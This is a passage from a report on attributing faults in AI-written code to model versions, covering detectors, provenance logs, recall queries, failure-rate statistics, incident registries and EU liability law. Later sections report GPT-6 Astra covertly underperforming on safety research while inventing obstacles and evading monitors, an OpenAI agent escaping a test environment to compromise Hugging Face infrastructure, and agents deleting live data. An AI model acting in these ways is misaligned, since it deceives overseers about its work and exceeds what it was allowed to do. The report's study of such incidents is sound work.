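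For Claude Code, the AUC stayed between 0.67 and 0.78, but the original cut-off caught at most 9.1% of its commits in any later month. Precision rose from 2.8% to 32%, but Claude Code's share of the commits also grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. The formula above gives a higher precision when this share, s, rises, even if the detector is no better.

### Why other studies report higher figures

In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026), Ghaleb reported an F1 score of 97.2% for identifying which agent wrote a pull request. F1 combines precision and recall. The data were 33,580 pull requests from OpenAI Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

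This was an easier task than the one Horikawa and colleagues set. Every pull request came from one of five known agents, so the program wasn't tested on code from people or unknown agents. A pull request also contains more text than a commit, including a title, a description and often several commit messages. The average gives most weight to Codex, which produced 65% of the pull requests and was among the easiest to recognise. The program identified only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests.

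*AgenTag* (2026), also by Ghaleb, removed the agents' signatures and added 6,618 pull requests labelled as human. It separated agents from people with an F1 of 0.89, but on samples with equal numbers of each. Precision would be lower at a realistic share of agent work, for the reason shown above.

AgenTag named the agent with an F1 of 0.96 when larger groups counted for more and 0.84 when all five agents counted equally. Nearly all of the signal came from descriptions and commit messages, which gave an F1 of 0.89 on a more balanced sample, compared with 0.59 for the code alone. Claude Code was the hardest to recognise without its signature. Its F1 from text fell from 0.72 to 0.45 when Ghaleb removed the markers.

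Weighted F1 can also hide poor precision. On Horikawa and colleagues' full test set, the detector that was usually wrong when it flagged a commit as AI-written still had a weighted F1 of 0.919, because most commits were written by humans and it usually classified those correctly.

Even the descriptions of agents' habits need checking. Ghaleb's first study reported that long, multi-line commit messages distinguished Codex. AgenTag checked the direction of the difference and found that Codex's messages were unusually short, which is why message format had helped to identify it. An investigator who relied on the first description would have looked for the opposite pattern.

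AgenTag also found open signs of AI use in 5% of the pull requests labelled human. For agents missing from the training data, it reached an AUC of 0.84, which Ghaleb says "supports triage rather than adjudication".

### Naming a model from the code alone

Sometimes an investigator has only the code, with no commit message. For *Code Fingerprints*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models solve the same 2,869 programming exercises. Comparing different models' answers to the same exercise helped their classifier separate a model's style from the content of the task. The classifier reached an F1 of about 93% on code without comments and 98% on code with them. When they trained it on C, Go and Java and tested it on Python without comments, its accuracy was 69.7%.

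That experiment distinguished four companies' models, which is much easier than distinguishing versions. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether code can be traced to a version. Its classifier identified the right model 95.8% of the time among five GPT models and 88.5% of the time among 20 models from several companies. It still worked well after a program had shortened the variable names, so it wasn't relying only on those names. Most mistakes within the GPT family were between closely related models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

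These results show that models have recognisable coding styles. But every program in the test came from a model on the list, and no person or second model had edited it. Tihanyi and colleagues leave unlisted models and changes over time to future work.

Larger and more varied collections give much worse results. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) used code from 77 models, and classifiers had to identify only the model's family, such as Qwen or Gemini. The best classifier had an F1 of about 0.33, with each family counting equally. It recognised 81% of the OpenAI samples, which came from two models, but only 7% of the DeepSeek samples. The average F1 across all classifiers was 0.149 for models in the training data and 0.046 for models outside it. Random guessing scored 0.057 on the whole test.

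Code written partly by a human and partly by a model is also hard to attribute. In another AICD Bench task, which included human code that a model had rewritten or completed, the best classifier labelled 58% of these hybrid samples as entirely AI-written.

Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, found a similar gap between the first and third questions in a small study of 528 snippets. A classifier distinguished human code from model code with 93% accuracy, compared with 78% for always guessing the most common answer. It identified the correct model out of seven only 48% of the time.

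An accuracy figure can be worthless unless it is compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common source. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report that one of their classifiers identified the source of code with 88.4% accuracy. Since 88.4% of the code was human, a program that always answered "human" would have done as well. The classifier's macro F1, which counts each source equally, was 0.086, and rose to 0.345 after they gave the rarer sources more weight in training.

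A model's coding style also depends on its prompt and sampling settings, as *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) points out. A project instruction file that asks for short functions without comments might make code from two models look more alike, or make code from one model look like the work of two.

If the agent service is still running, the investigator can test it directly. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, gave coding agents fixed tasks and watched how they checked their edits, recovered from failures and handled tests that contradicted the instructions. Depending on the harness, this identified the correct model out of 24 known ones 91% to 99% of the time. When the test included models outside those 24, balanced accuracy was about 80%. The method needs reference runs for each harness. It doesn't work on finished code and, like other tests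 of a live service, can't identify the model behind past work.

### Looking for other records

Suppose the shop finds an error in its sales-tax code. The code reached the hosting service on 1 July 2026, without a trailer or a session log.

Release dates are the quickest check. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, so it can't have written code older than that unless somebody had early access. The same check works for agents. Horikawa and colleagues date the public preview of GitHub's Copilot coding agent to 19 May 2025 and the public beta of Google Jules to the following day, so the public versions can't have written code from before those dates. The investigator should use the time when the hosting service received the code, because users can set commit dates themselves. Shutdown dates are weaker evidence, since a model retired in June could have written code in May that stayed on a laptop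 until July.

The shop should next ask its model providers for records. *FALC* (2026), a paper on AI forensics, notes that providers typically keep usage and billing records and may also log requests and responses. A bill might show that the shop's account used only two models in the last week of June. That would shorten the list of candidate models but wouldn't connect either one to the tax code. A developer might also have used a personal account, which the shop's bill wouldn't show. A logged response that contains the faulty lines would be far stronger evidence.

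A developer's computer may still hold a record of the session that produced the code. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined OpenClaw, an agent that saves its session transcripts on the user's machine. Each transcript starts with the time and the working folder, so an investigator can look for sessions that began in the right project before the code appeared. However, OpenClaw deletes its separate runtime logs after 24 hours.

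Programs that run models locally also leave evidence. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) lists prompt histories, downloaded models and activity logs among the files left by Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, though each program stores them differently. A downloaded model file can show exactly which weights were available, but the investigator needs a prompt or log entry to show that anyone used them for the tax code.

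Editor telemetry can connect a prompt to the edits that followed it. Chat logs and Git history don't show that connection when examined separately. *RECAP* (2026) describes a VS Code extension that saves AI chats alongside a detailed history of code changes. In a course with 41 students, it captured 2,034 prompts and 8,239 edits. Such an extension would help the shop only if someone had installed it before July.

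Interviews can fill some gaps, particularly if the investigator asks which tools and accounts a developer was using and where the chat history might be. The investigator should check the answers against other records.

Suspicion and a contributor's own account can both fail to establish whether AI wrote a piece of code, as in a dispute that Horikawa and colleagues describe. A contributor to an open-source media player submitted a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said that AI had only provided autocompletion. The commits had no agent signature, and the available evidence doesn't settle who was right.

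### From a lead to a finding

Detectors are good enough to help a team choose what to review. If the team can check only 100 of 10,000 unsigned commits, agents would have written about 32 of the 100 most suspicious, at the rates Horikawa and colleagues found, compared with about 6 of 100 chosen at random. A detector can also suggest whose computer to search first for a session file. In either use, a wrong guess wastes some time, but the reviewer still judges the code on its merits.

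A detector's score does not justify disciplining a developer, blaming a model or assigning liability. At a precision of 33.2%, a flagged commit is twice as likely to have been written by a human as by an agent. Even a correct flag doesn't identify the model version or show what anyone asked it to do. A provider's log or a session file that contains the faulty lines can support a finding about authorship if the investigator can establish where it came from and that nobody has altered it. Without such a record, the findings should list the model as unknown, along with any versions that the dates and billing records have ruled out.

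The shop may learn something useful without identifying the version. If three candidates remain, it can replay the tax task with each. If one fails much more often than the others, the shop has a reason to avoid that version for this work, but no proof that it wrote the code.

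## Finding patterns across incidents

When a team traces a fault to a model version, that version's other work may contain the same fault. The team can search for it the way a carmaker uses batch numbers in a recall to find every car with the same defective part. The team can also use its records to compare how often different versions fail, but this is much easier to get wrong than the search.

### Recall searches

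The shop's refund function could charge customers for returning goods, because it subtracted a fee without checking that the result stayed above zero. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote it in session `7f3c19`. Suppose replays show that Opus 5.5 often leaves out this check. The shop then needs a list of every commit from a session that used Opus 5.5. If it keeps its configuration records in a database, with one row per request and one per commit, the query is short:

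```sql
SELECT DISTINCT c.commit_id, c.session_id
FROM requests AS r
JOIN commits AS c ON c.session_id = r.session_id
WHERE r.model_served = 'claude-opus-5-5';
```

The query searches on the model served, because a search on the model requested would miss any session that fell back to Opus 5.5 when another model was overloaded. It lists every commit from a session in which Opus 5.5 answered even one request, so it returns slightly more commits than necessary. That's acceptable in a recall, because an unnecessary check takes a few minutes.

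A team without such a database can search its commit messages instead:

```
git log --all --grep='claude-opus-5-5' -- billing/
```

This works only if the harness wrote the exact model ID into each trailer and the trailers survived squashing.

Suppose the query returns 1,200 commits, and 90 of them calculate amounts of money. The shop tests those 90 using small payments and late returns, and finds the error in 7. Before blaming the version, it should run the same tests on 90 similar commits by other models and by people. If 6 of those also have the error, the shop should check all its billing code, because the choice of model made little difference. If none of them have it, searching by version was the right approach.

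| Record | Use in the search | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model served, for each request | Finds the sessions | Fallbacks and moved aliases hide some of the work |
| Session identifier on each commit | Leads from sessions to code | The shop has to match times and file names |
| Build and deployment logs | Show which faulty code is running | The shop can't tell which faults are urgent |
| Tool calls, with their targets | Find direct actions, such as deletions | There is no commit to search for |

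None of these records has to include the text of a conversation, so the search still works after the shop has deleted it.

The same method works for other parts of the configuration. H. Koster's agent deleted real orders because of an out-of-date wiki page, so a team would search for every session that read version 14 of page 88, whichever model ran. For the Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning in spring 2026, a team would search for sessions on the affected models and harness versions with a gap of more than an hour between two requests. Anthropic's postmortem gave those details, but a team could use them only if it had logged the harness version and the time of each request.

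A recall also needs a precise description of the error. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 87 kinds of problem that developers had attributed to AI-written code. The researchers read each of 914 commits from 2022 to 2025 whose messages seemed to blame an AI tool for a fault, because a message like "fix bugs by Cursor" could mean that Cursor had caused the bugs or found them. They also read 299 shared conversations with ChatGPT and interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools.

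The catalogue's labels are specific enough to guide a search of the code, such as "hard-coded invalid value/placeholder" rather than "functional bug". But the commit messages it quotes name a tool or a model family, such as Copilot or GPT-4, so readers can't tell from it which model version tends to make which error.

Attackers can search for recurring errors too. Researcher Hanqing Zhao warned in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* (April 2026) that millions of developers using the same models will end up with the same bugs, so somebody who finds one can scan thousands of projects for it. A team that learns of a recurring security fault therefore has a reason to finish its own search before publishing the details.

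### Vibe Security Radar

Hanqing Zhao founded Vibe Security Radar, a public tracker that works in the opposite direction from a recall. It starts with published vulnerabilities and looks for an AI tool's signature on the code that introduced them. "Vibe coding" means letting an AI tool write software and accepting the result with little or no reading. The project uses this procedure:

1. Collect security advisories from public databases. Many have a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability.
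2. Find the commit that fixed each vulnerability, from the advisory's links or a search of GitHub.
3. Trace the repaired lines back to earlier commits with `git blame`, in the manner of SZZ.
4. Check those commits for co-author trailers, bot email addresses and other marks of about 40 AI tools, leaving out routine bots that only update dependencies.
5. Have a language model study the fix, then judge whether each signed commit really introduced the vulnerability.

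The third and fifth steps are the weakest. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) cites research in which SZZ-style tools struggled to identify the commits that introduced vulnerabilities, and agents did better but still made mistakes. According to the project's methodology page, the fifth step uses Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model that may misjudge borderline cases. The code repository describes a more thorough version, in which an agent with access to the Git history investigates the cases that remain after a first screening. Georgia Tech SSLab, the security lab behind the project, puts the precision of that screening at about 80%.

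By 20 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had confirmed 74 vulnerabilities among 43,849 advisories. Georgia Tech rated 14 of them critical and 25 high. About 18 dated from 2025, and the monthly count rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and 35 in March. A later snapshot, with coverage to 24 March, shows 78 cases among 46,831 advisories. Tracing could begin for only about 11,200 of those advisories, the 24% with a known fix.

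The true number is probably much higher. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Hanqing Zhao estimated five to ten times as many cases, or roughly 400 to 700 across open-source software. His main example was the agent OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories. Its developers relied heavily on vibe coding but had removed most traces of it, so only about 20 cases could be confirmed. This is a rough basis for an estimate, because nobody knows how many of the other 280 came from AI-written code, and OpenClaw isn't typical of projects that keep their AI signatures.

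Hanqing Zhao also argued that the total is too low to be complete. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, he said that Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. If AI were behind only 74 of some 50,000 vulnerabilities, its code would be orders of magnitude safer than human code, which he doesn't believe. He is right that the count reflects what the project can detect, but his comparison exaggerates the gap between AI and human code. Many advisories concern code that people wrote years before these agents existed, and much of the recent AI code hasn't been in use long enough for anyone to find its flaws. A fair comparison would use vulnerable and sound code from the same months.

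Claude Code accounted for 27 of March's 35 cases, GitHub Copilot for four, Devin for two, and Cursor and a tool called Aether for one each. Hanqing Zhao attributed Claude Code's lead mostly to the fact that it "always leaves a signature", while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. The tracker also doesn't adjust for how much each tool is used, so its counts can't be used to judge whether Claude Code is more or less dangerous than Copilot. The rise in cases from January to March may likewise reflect greater use, since the use of coding agents was growing quickly.

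The dashboard's published table also lists only the tool. A trailer may include a model name, as at Moonwell, so somebody could sort part of the list by version.

Anyone who counts AI signatures on security work should also check what each signed commit did. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) looks for traces of AI tools on commits cited in reviewed advisories, which are often the repairs. A Claude trailer on a repair means Claude helped remove a vulnerability, so counting it as a failure would reverse its meaning. The paper also warns that Git metadata is self-declared and that a tool can share a name with a person.

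### Faults in 302,600 signed commits

Published vulnerabilities are rare, so it takes a long time to collect enough of them for a useful comparison. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) counted much smaller faults. They collected 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub projects, identified by explicit signatures of Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. They then used static analysis, which checks code for known problems without running it, on the versions of each changed file from just before and just after the commit.

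A problem counted as introduced by a commit if the analysis found it after the commit, found no matching problem before, and placed it on a line the commit had changed. Without matching, adding ten lines at the top of a file would make every old problem in it look new, because each would have moved down ten lines.

This produced 484,366 problems. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain without breaking it. Another 6.0% were errors that could make a program fail, and 4.7% were security issues. In one case, Devin passed a variable `cache` to a function without defining it, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix the error.

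| Tool | Commits | Commits that introduced a problem | Problems per commit | Problems per faulty commit (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub Copilot | 118,012 | 7.5% | 1.30 | 17 |
| Devin | 14,302 | 9.4% | 0.89 | 9 |
| Cursor | 19,587 | 10.9% | 1.59 | 15 |
| Claude | 138,249 | 11.5% | 1.95 | 17 |
| Gemini | 12,429 | 14.8% | 1.39 | 9 |

The ranking depends on the measure. Gemini has the highest share of faulty commits, but Claude has the most problems per commit, because a faulty Claude commit had almost twice as many problems as a faulty Gemini one. Claude's code might be worse, or its commits might just be larger. Small differences between models deserve little weight, because the percentages in the table imply about 30,000 faulty commits, while the paper's total is 27,677.

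Liu and colleagues checked their method by hand. All 99 of the commits they could verify had been attributed to the right tool, and about 86% of the reported problems were real. They also tracked the problems over time, and 22.7% remained in the latest version of the project. AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added about one and a half times as many security issues as they removed.

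For tracing incidents, the study's main limitation is that it groups all Claude versions together, and does the same for the other tools. The dataset is public, so someone could repeat the comparison by version where the trailers name one. Static analysis also misses the kind of mistake that caused the Moonwell loss, because code that leaves out a multiplication can still pass its checks.

### Failure rates and exposure

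To compare two versions fairly, a team divides each one's faults by its exposure, the amount of work it did:

failure rate = faults / exposure

Suppose a company traced 40 faults to the 400,000 lines of code that version A wrote, and 15 faults to the 100,000 lines that version B wrote. B has fewer faults but a higher rate, 0.15 per thousand lines against A's 0.10. A manager who saw only those figures might ban B.

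The company had given B a larger share of the difficult work, however:

| | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical code | 20 faults in 50,000 lines (0.40 per thousand) | 11 in 30,000 (0.37) |
| Routine code | 20 in 350,000 (0.06) | 4 in 70,000 (0.06) |
| All code | 40 in 400,000 (0.10) | 15 in 100,000 (0.15) |

B is slightly better on critical code, and the two are equal on routine code. B's overall fault rate is higher only because 30% of its lines were critical, compared with 12.5% of A's. The type of task affects both the choice of version and the chance of a fault, which statisticians call confounding. This can easily happen when a company saves its newest model for its hardest problems.

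The company can correct for this by calculating what B's rate would have been with A's mix of work:

0.125 × 0.367 + 0.875 × 0.057 ≈ 0.096 faults per thousand lines

That is close to A's 0.10, but the counts are too small to show that the versions are equally good. On critical code, the 95% interval for B's fault rate runs from about 0.4 to 1.9 times A's. Even the original comparison was inconclusive, with an interval from about 0.8 to 2.7. The company would need about 784,000 lines from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 0.10 and 0.15.

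Lines of code are also a crude measure of exposure, because a version that writes long-winded code gets a lower failure rate for the same number of faults. Completed tasks are often a better denominator, and for direct actions the team could count tool calls that change something. If A's code has been running for a year and B's for a month, users have also had much longer to find A's faults. Counting only the faults that appear within 90 days of release treats both versions alike.

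The team should decide which code is critical before it looks at the faults. Otherwise people will tend to label code critical because it failed.

### Skill and signatures

Splitting the work by task doesn't remove differences between the people who use each version. An experienced developer may write clearer requests and catch more errors before committing. If such developers move to a new version first, it will initially look better than it is, then seem to get worse as everyone else adopts it, even though the model hasn't changed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that usage and context may explain some of the differences they found between tools. As with the kernel patches, comparing work the same developer did using A and using B removes much of the problem.

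Uneven signing is harder to correct for. Suppose tools C and D each write a million commits and introduce 60 vulnerabilities. C signs everything and D signs a quarter of its commits. A tracker that relies on signatures will find 60 cases for C and about 15 for D, so C looks four times as bad. Dividing by signed commits instead of all commits gives both tools the same rate, 0.06 per thousand. But this works only if signed and unsigned commits are equally safe. It fails if, for example, developers remove signatures mainly from code they haven't reviewed.

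Within one company, the cleanest solution is to assign the version at random. The harness picks A or B for each task, regardless of who asked or how hard the task looks, and records the choice. Over enough tasks, task difficulty and user skill even out between the two versions, as do differences nobody thought to measure. This is practical only when the team would accept either version, and detecting rare faults takes many tasks. Public data can't provide a similar comparison because the developers have already chosen their tools.

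### Incident registries

Registries collect reports from many organisations, so they can include failures that no single team would see. They record little about model versions.

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe 487 events involving AI agents, disclosed from 2022 to September 2026. They gathered 602 candidates from sources such as security advisories, court records and news reports, and merged 115 duplicates. Each record has a permanent number, a link to a source and a quotation from it. It also notes how the event became public, how independently the agent was working, what triggered the event, which safeguards the source mentions, and whether anyone suffered real harm.

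The last field separates realised harm from demonstrations, which other lists mix together. Replit's deletion of a live database counts as realised harm. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack or attempt observed in real use | 110 | 92 |
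| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by a researcher or vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Kumar and colleagues warn against treating these counts as failure rates or vendor rankings. For example, among generative systems whose own actions played a part in the event, realised harm appeared in 8% of the records for simple assistants and 54% for fully autonomous agents. This comparison is misleading in the same way as the one between versions A and B. Most of the assistant records were researchers' reports and demonstrations, which almost never involve real harm, while over half of the autonomous agent records were attacks or failures in real use. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group the same mix of record types, using the full catalogue, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for autonomous agents. Most of the apparent effect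 of autonomy disappeared, though some of the groups are too small for a firm conclusion.

The fields the researchers describe include the vendor but not the model version. A record includes the version only if its source mentions it, so the registry has no reliable count of records that identify one. Other information that would help establish cause is also often missing. The agent's level of tool access is unknown in all 487 records, and the sources for 390 don't report whether a safeguard worked. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the public site, states that its counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked". The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

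The OECD's monitor covers far more events in less depth. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor starts with a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. OpenAI models pick out the events that involve AI harm or a plausible risk of it, and another OpenAI model writes each entry's title, summary and other details from three articles. The listed details include the type of harm, its severity, the people affected and the country, but again no model version. Reporters rarely have access to a configuration record, so a model version field would probably stay empty for most entries.

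The monitor writes an event's summary when it first adds the entry, and it adds articles to the event for only four days. A technical investigation usually takes longer. If a later report clears the model or names a different version, the monitor may file it as a separate event and leave the original summary unchanged. The Moonwell entry came from this process.

The OECD also wants people to submit incidents directly. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out 29 criteria for such reports, seven of them mandatory. The 88 candidates they chose from included the model's type, its capacity to change after deployment and the rights to use it. Direct submissions could help much more than news articles, because the person reporting might have the logs. A form with fields for the exact model ID and harness version would let a registry connect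 two incidents that had nothing else in common.

### What a developer can see

Some patterns never produce an incident report because nobody outside the developer recognises a failure. OpenAI described one in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when they used it for safety research. They tested this with matched coding tasks framed as either safety or capabilities research.

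GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items under the capabilities framing and about 10% under the safety framing, and it didn't disclose that it was doing less. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Astra's drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI says that for many of them, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. The monitors that should have caught the behaviour mostly missed it.

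A customer with one unfinished task would have had no reason to suspect this problem, because the model left 84% of the items incomplete even under the better framing. The problem is visible only when comparing the completion rates under the two framings. By the formula for replays, an experiment would need about 490 graded items under each framing for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, and more if items from the same task tend to fail together.

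An outsider who already suspected the gap could run such an experiment on the released models. OpenAI also had versions from partway through training, which customers don't see. It used them to find that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its work, but even then it did not find the exact cause.

The case also shows why calling a model "better" or "worse" requires naming the task. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI had reported that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The two findings can both be true, and a team that chose Astra for its overall result would still have been exposed to the problem in this case if it did safety research.

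### Reporting a pattern to someone who can fix it

Who the shop should tell depends on which part of the configuration is at fault. The shop can correct its own wiki page. It should report a harmful system prompt or lost context to the harness's developer, and a tendency in the weights or a server fault to the model provider. When the evidence doesn't show which company's part is at fault, the shop should tell both, since each can rule out its own part.

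A useful report about the refund error would include the model ID, harness version, effort level, a small task that reproduces the error, and the error rates (7 faulty commits out of 90, against 6 or none in the comparison group). The team should also send the identifiers of a few affected requests before the provider deletes its logs, even if the team hasn't finished its analysis.

Fixing a model doesn't fix the code it has already written. If each model ID always refers to the same version, the corrected model gets a new ID, and the old one keeps making the error for everyone who still uses it. The provider knows which accounts used the faulty version, while each customer knows which of the resulting code is still running. A recall requires both pieces of information, so the provider has to publish the affected versions, the dates, and a description of the error precise enough to search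 for.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) explains why incident reports matter even for well-tested models. Audits before release can't prevent every incident, and some capabilities may emerge unexpectedly after deployment. Users will often be the first to notice, and they have to be willing to report it.

Blame makes developers less willing to report incidents. A developer who reports that an agent's code lost money also reveals who requested the code and who approved it. If Koster expects a reprimand, the easiest way to avoid one is to repair the data quietly or remove the trailer from the next commit. The company's figures would then improve even though its software hadn't. Tufano and colleagues could study messages such as "fix syntax errors caused by me trusting Copilot" only because the developers who wrote them didn't mind admitting their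 mistakes.

Companies face a similar incentive. Kumar and colleagues note that vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible in public records. OpenAI itself published the finding about Astra, so ranking developers by known faults would lower OpenAI's position and raise that of any developer that had never looked for faults.

Aviation's partial answer is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others voluntarily report problems, including their own mistakes. NASA, rather than the regulator that licenses pilots, runs the system and removes names from the reports. NASA also warns that voluntary reports can't show how often something happens. A software company could likewise send incident reports to someone who has no say in the reporter's pay or promotion, and use them to learn what goes wrong. It should calculate failure rates from records that the harness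 writes automatically for every task.

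## Using the records for liability and reporting

A company that protects employees who report their mistakes can still face claims from people its software has harmed. Once somebody sues or a regulator asks questions, outsiders will want to read the company's session logs and configuration records.

### What a claimant has to prove

People who sue over faulty software mostly claim negligence or product liability. For negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant had a duty to take care and breached it. For product liability, the claimant must show that the product was defective, and the manufacturer can't escape liability by proving that it was careful. In both cases, the claimant must also prove that the breach or defect caused harm.

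Suppose a company sells a photo storage app. In January 2027 it releases a feature that an agent wrote to delete duplicates. The feature treats any two photos with the same file name as copies. Different cameras use the same names, such as IMG_0001, so a user with two cameras loses 3,000 family photos.

| What the user has to show | Records that bear on it |
| --- | --- |
| Harm | The app's storage log; copies or lists of the photos on the user's own devices |
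| A defect | The released version of the app, tested with two different photos of the same name |
| A breach of duty (negligence only) | The request to the agent, the tests, what the developer saw before approving the feature, earlier complaints |
| Causation | The deletion log, with the app's version number; build and deployment records |

To establish causation here, the user needs to show that the defect led to the loss. A simple test and the deletion log can do this without identifying the model that wrote the feature. Replays test whether another model would have been less likely to write the defect. This matters if somebody brings a claim against the model's provider or argues that the seller was careless to choose that model.

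Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. The earlier estimate that version B would have avoided at least two-thirds of A's failures seems to meet that standard, but the other side's expert would point out how imprecise the estimate is.

A simple record can be enough to establish liability. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The passenger had kept a screenshot of the answer, and nobody had to identify the model. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said.

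### The possible defendants

| Defendant | Likely accusation | Evidence it holds | Likely answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | The model often makes this error, and the provider gave no warning | Request logs, test results, reports from other customers | The customer's instructions or missing tests caused the failure |
| Harness maker | The harness lost context or ran a command without asking | Change log, system prompts, bug reports | The user had switched off the approval prompts |
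| Company that sold or deployed the system | It released the system without proper checks | Session logs, approvals, tests, complaints | It took reasonable care (no answer to a product liability claim) |
| Developer who approved the change | The review was careless | Little beyond memory, unless the employer shares its logs | The review screen didn't show the problem |

An employer is normally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, so the approving developer is more likely to be a witness than a defendant, though a freelancer has less protection.

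The line between provider and harness maker can be hard to draw. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore, OpenAI reported on 21 July 2026 that one of its agents had broken out of a test environment and compromised infrastructure at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CyberScoop reported in August that OpenAI had later found that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran in the production ChatGPT harness with ChatGPT's system prompt.

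A provider could use that figure to blame whoever ran the model without those protections. A claimant could use it to argue that the provider knew how dangerous the model was without them. In this case, OpenAI supplied both the model and the protections. When two different companies supply them, each will want to present the replay that changes only the other's part, so a court should ask for replays of every combination of the two.

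Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault, but needs records to do so.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May changed this date from 9 December. The old rules still apply to earlier products.

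Software now counts as a product under the directive. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the preamble treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers. A component's manufacturer is also liable if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer had agreed to include it.

This rule probably treats a model's faulty code and its direct actions differently. If the photo app runs a model that decides which pictures to delete, that model is part of the product, and its provider could be liable as a component manufacturer. If a model only wrote the deletion code, the finished app doesn't contain the model. The user could try to argue that the coding assistant was itself a defective product, but would have to show that a defect in the assistant caused the loss despite the seller's own review and tests, which puts the provider in a stronger position.

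Only people can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. Property used exclusively for work doesn't count, nor do data used for professional purposes. The family photos qualify, but the 40 orders that H. Koster's agent deleted and the production database that Replit's agent deleted wouldn't. Money lost without damage to property, as in the shop's double refunds, doesn't qualify either. In the cases that don't qualify, the injured party would need a contract claim or another kind of claim under national law.

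#### Disclosure and presumptions

The user first has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A court can then order the seller to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. Session logs and configuration records would be obvious requests. The court can also require the seller to present the evidence in an understandable form, rather than as a million lines of raw log.

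The burden of proof starts with the user, but the directive eases it with several presumptions:

- The court presumes a defect if the seller fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
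- It presumes a defect, causation or both if the user faces excessive difficulty in proving them, for example because of technical complexity, and shows that they are likely.

The seller may rebut any of these presumptions. In the photo case, the user could probably rely on the obvious malfunction without needing to read a session log. The presumption for technical difficulty would matter more if, say, an app's agent gave harmful medical advice after weeks of conversation.

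Under the directive, a product isn't defective solely because a better one exists or comes out later. A replay showing that the next version of a model fails a third as often therefore wouldn't be enough on its own to prove a defect. The claimant would have to show that the earlier version failed more often than people are entitled to expect.

A component manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the larger product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. A model provider would therefore want to see the app's system prompt and tool permissions. If the prompt contained an instruction to delete photos without confirmation, the provider would have a good argument that the fault lay in the app's design.

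#### Open-source software and time limits

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who contributes agent-written code to such a project isn't liable under it. But a company that builds the project into a paid product is liable for defects in that component, and can't recover the money from anyone under the directive. The company has good reason to keep its own record of where the code came from, since the kernel's practice of making a human submitter responsible doesn't shift that liability to the submitter.

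A user has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 if a personal injury was slow to appear. The imaginary shop kept its file-editing sessions for 90 days. A company on that schedule would have deleted the log of the photo feature by the summer of 2027, though users could still sue for another nine years. It should keep at least the model IDs, hashes and approvals for the full ten years.

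#### National laws

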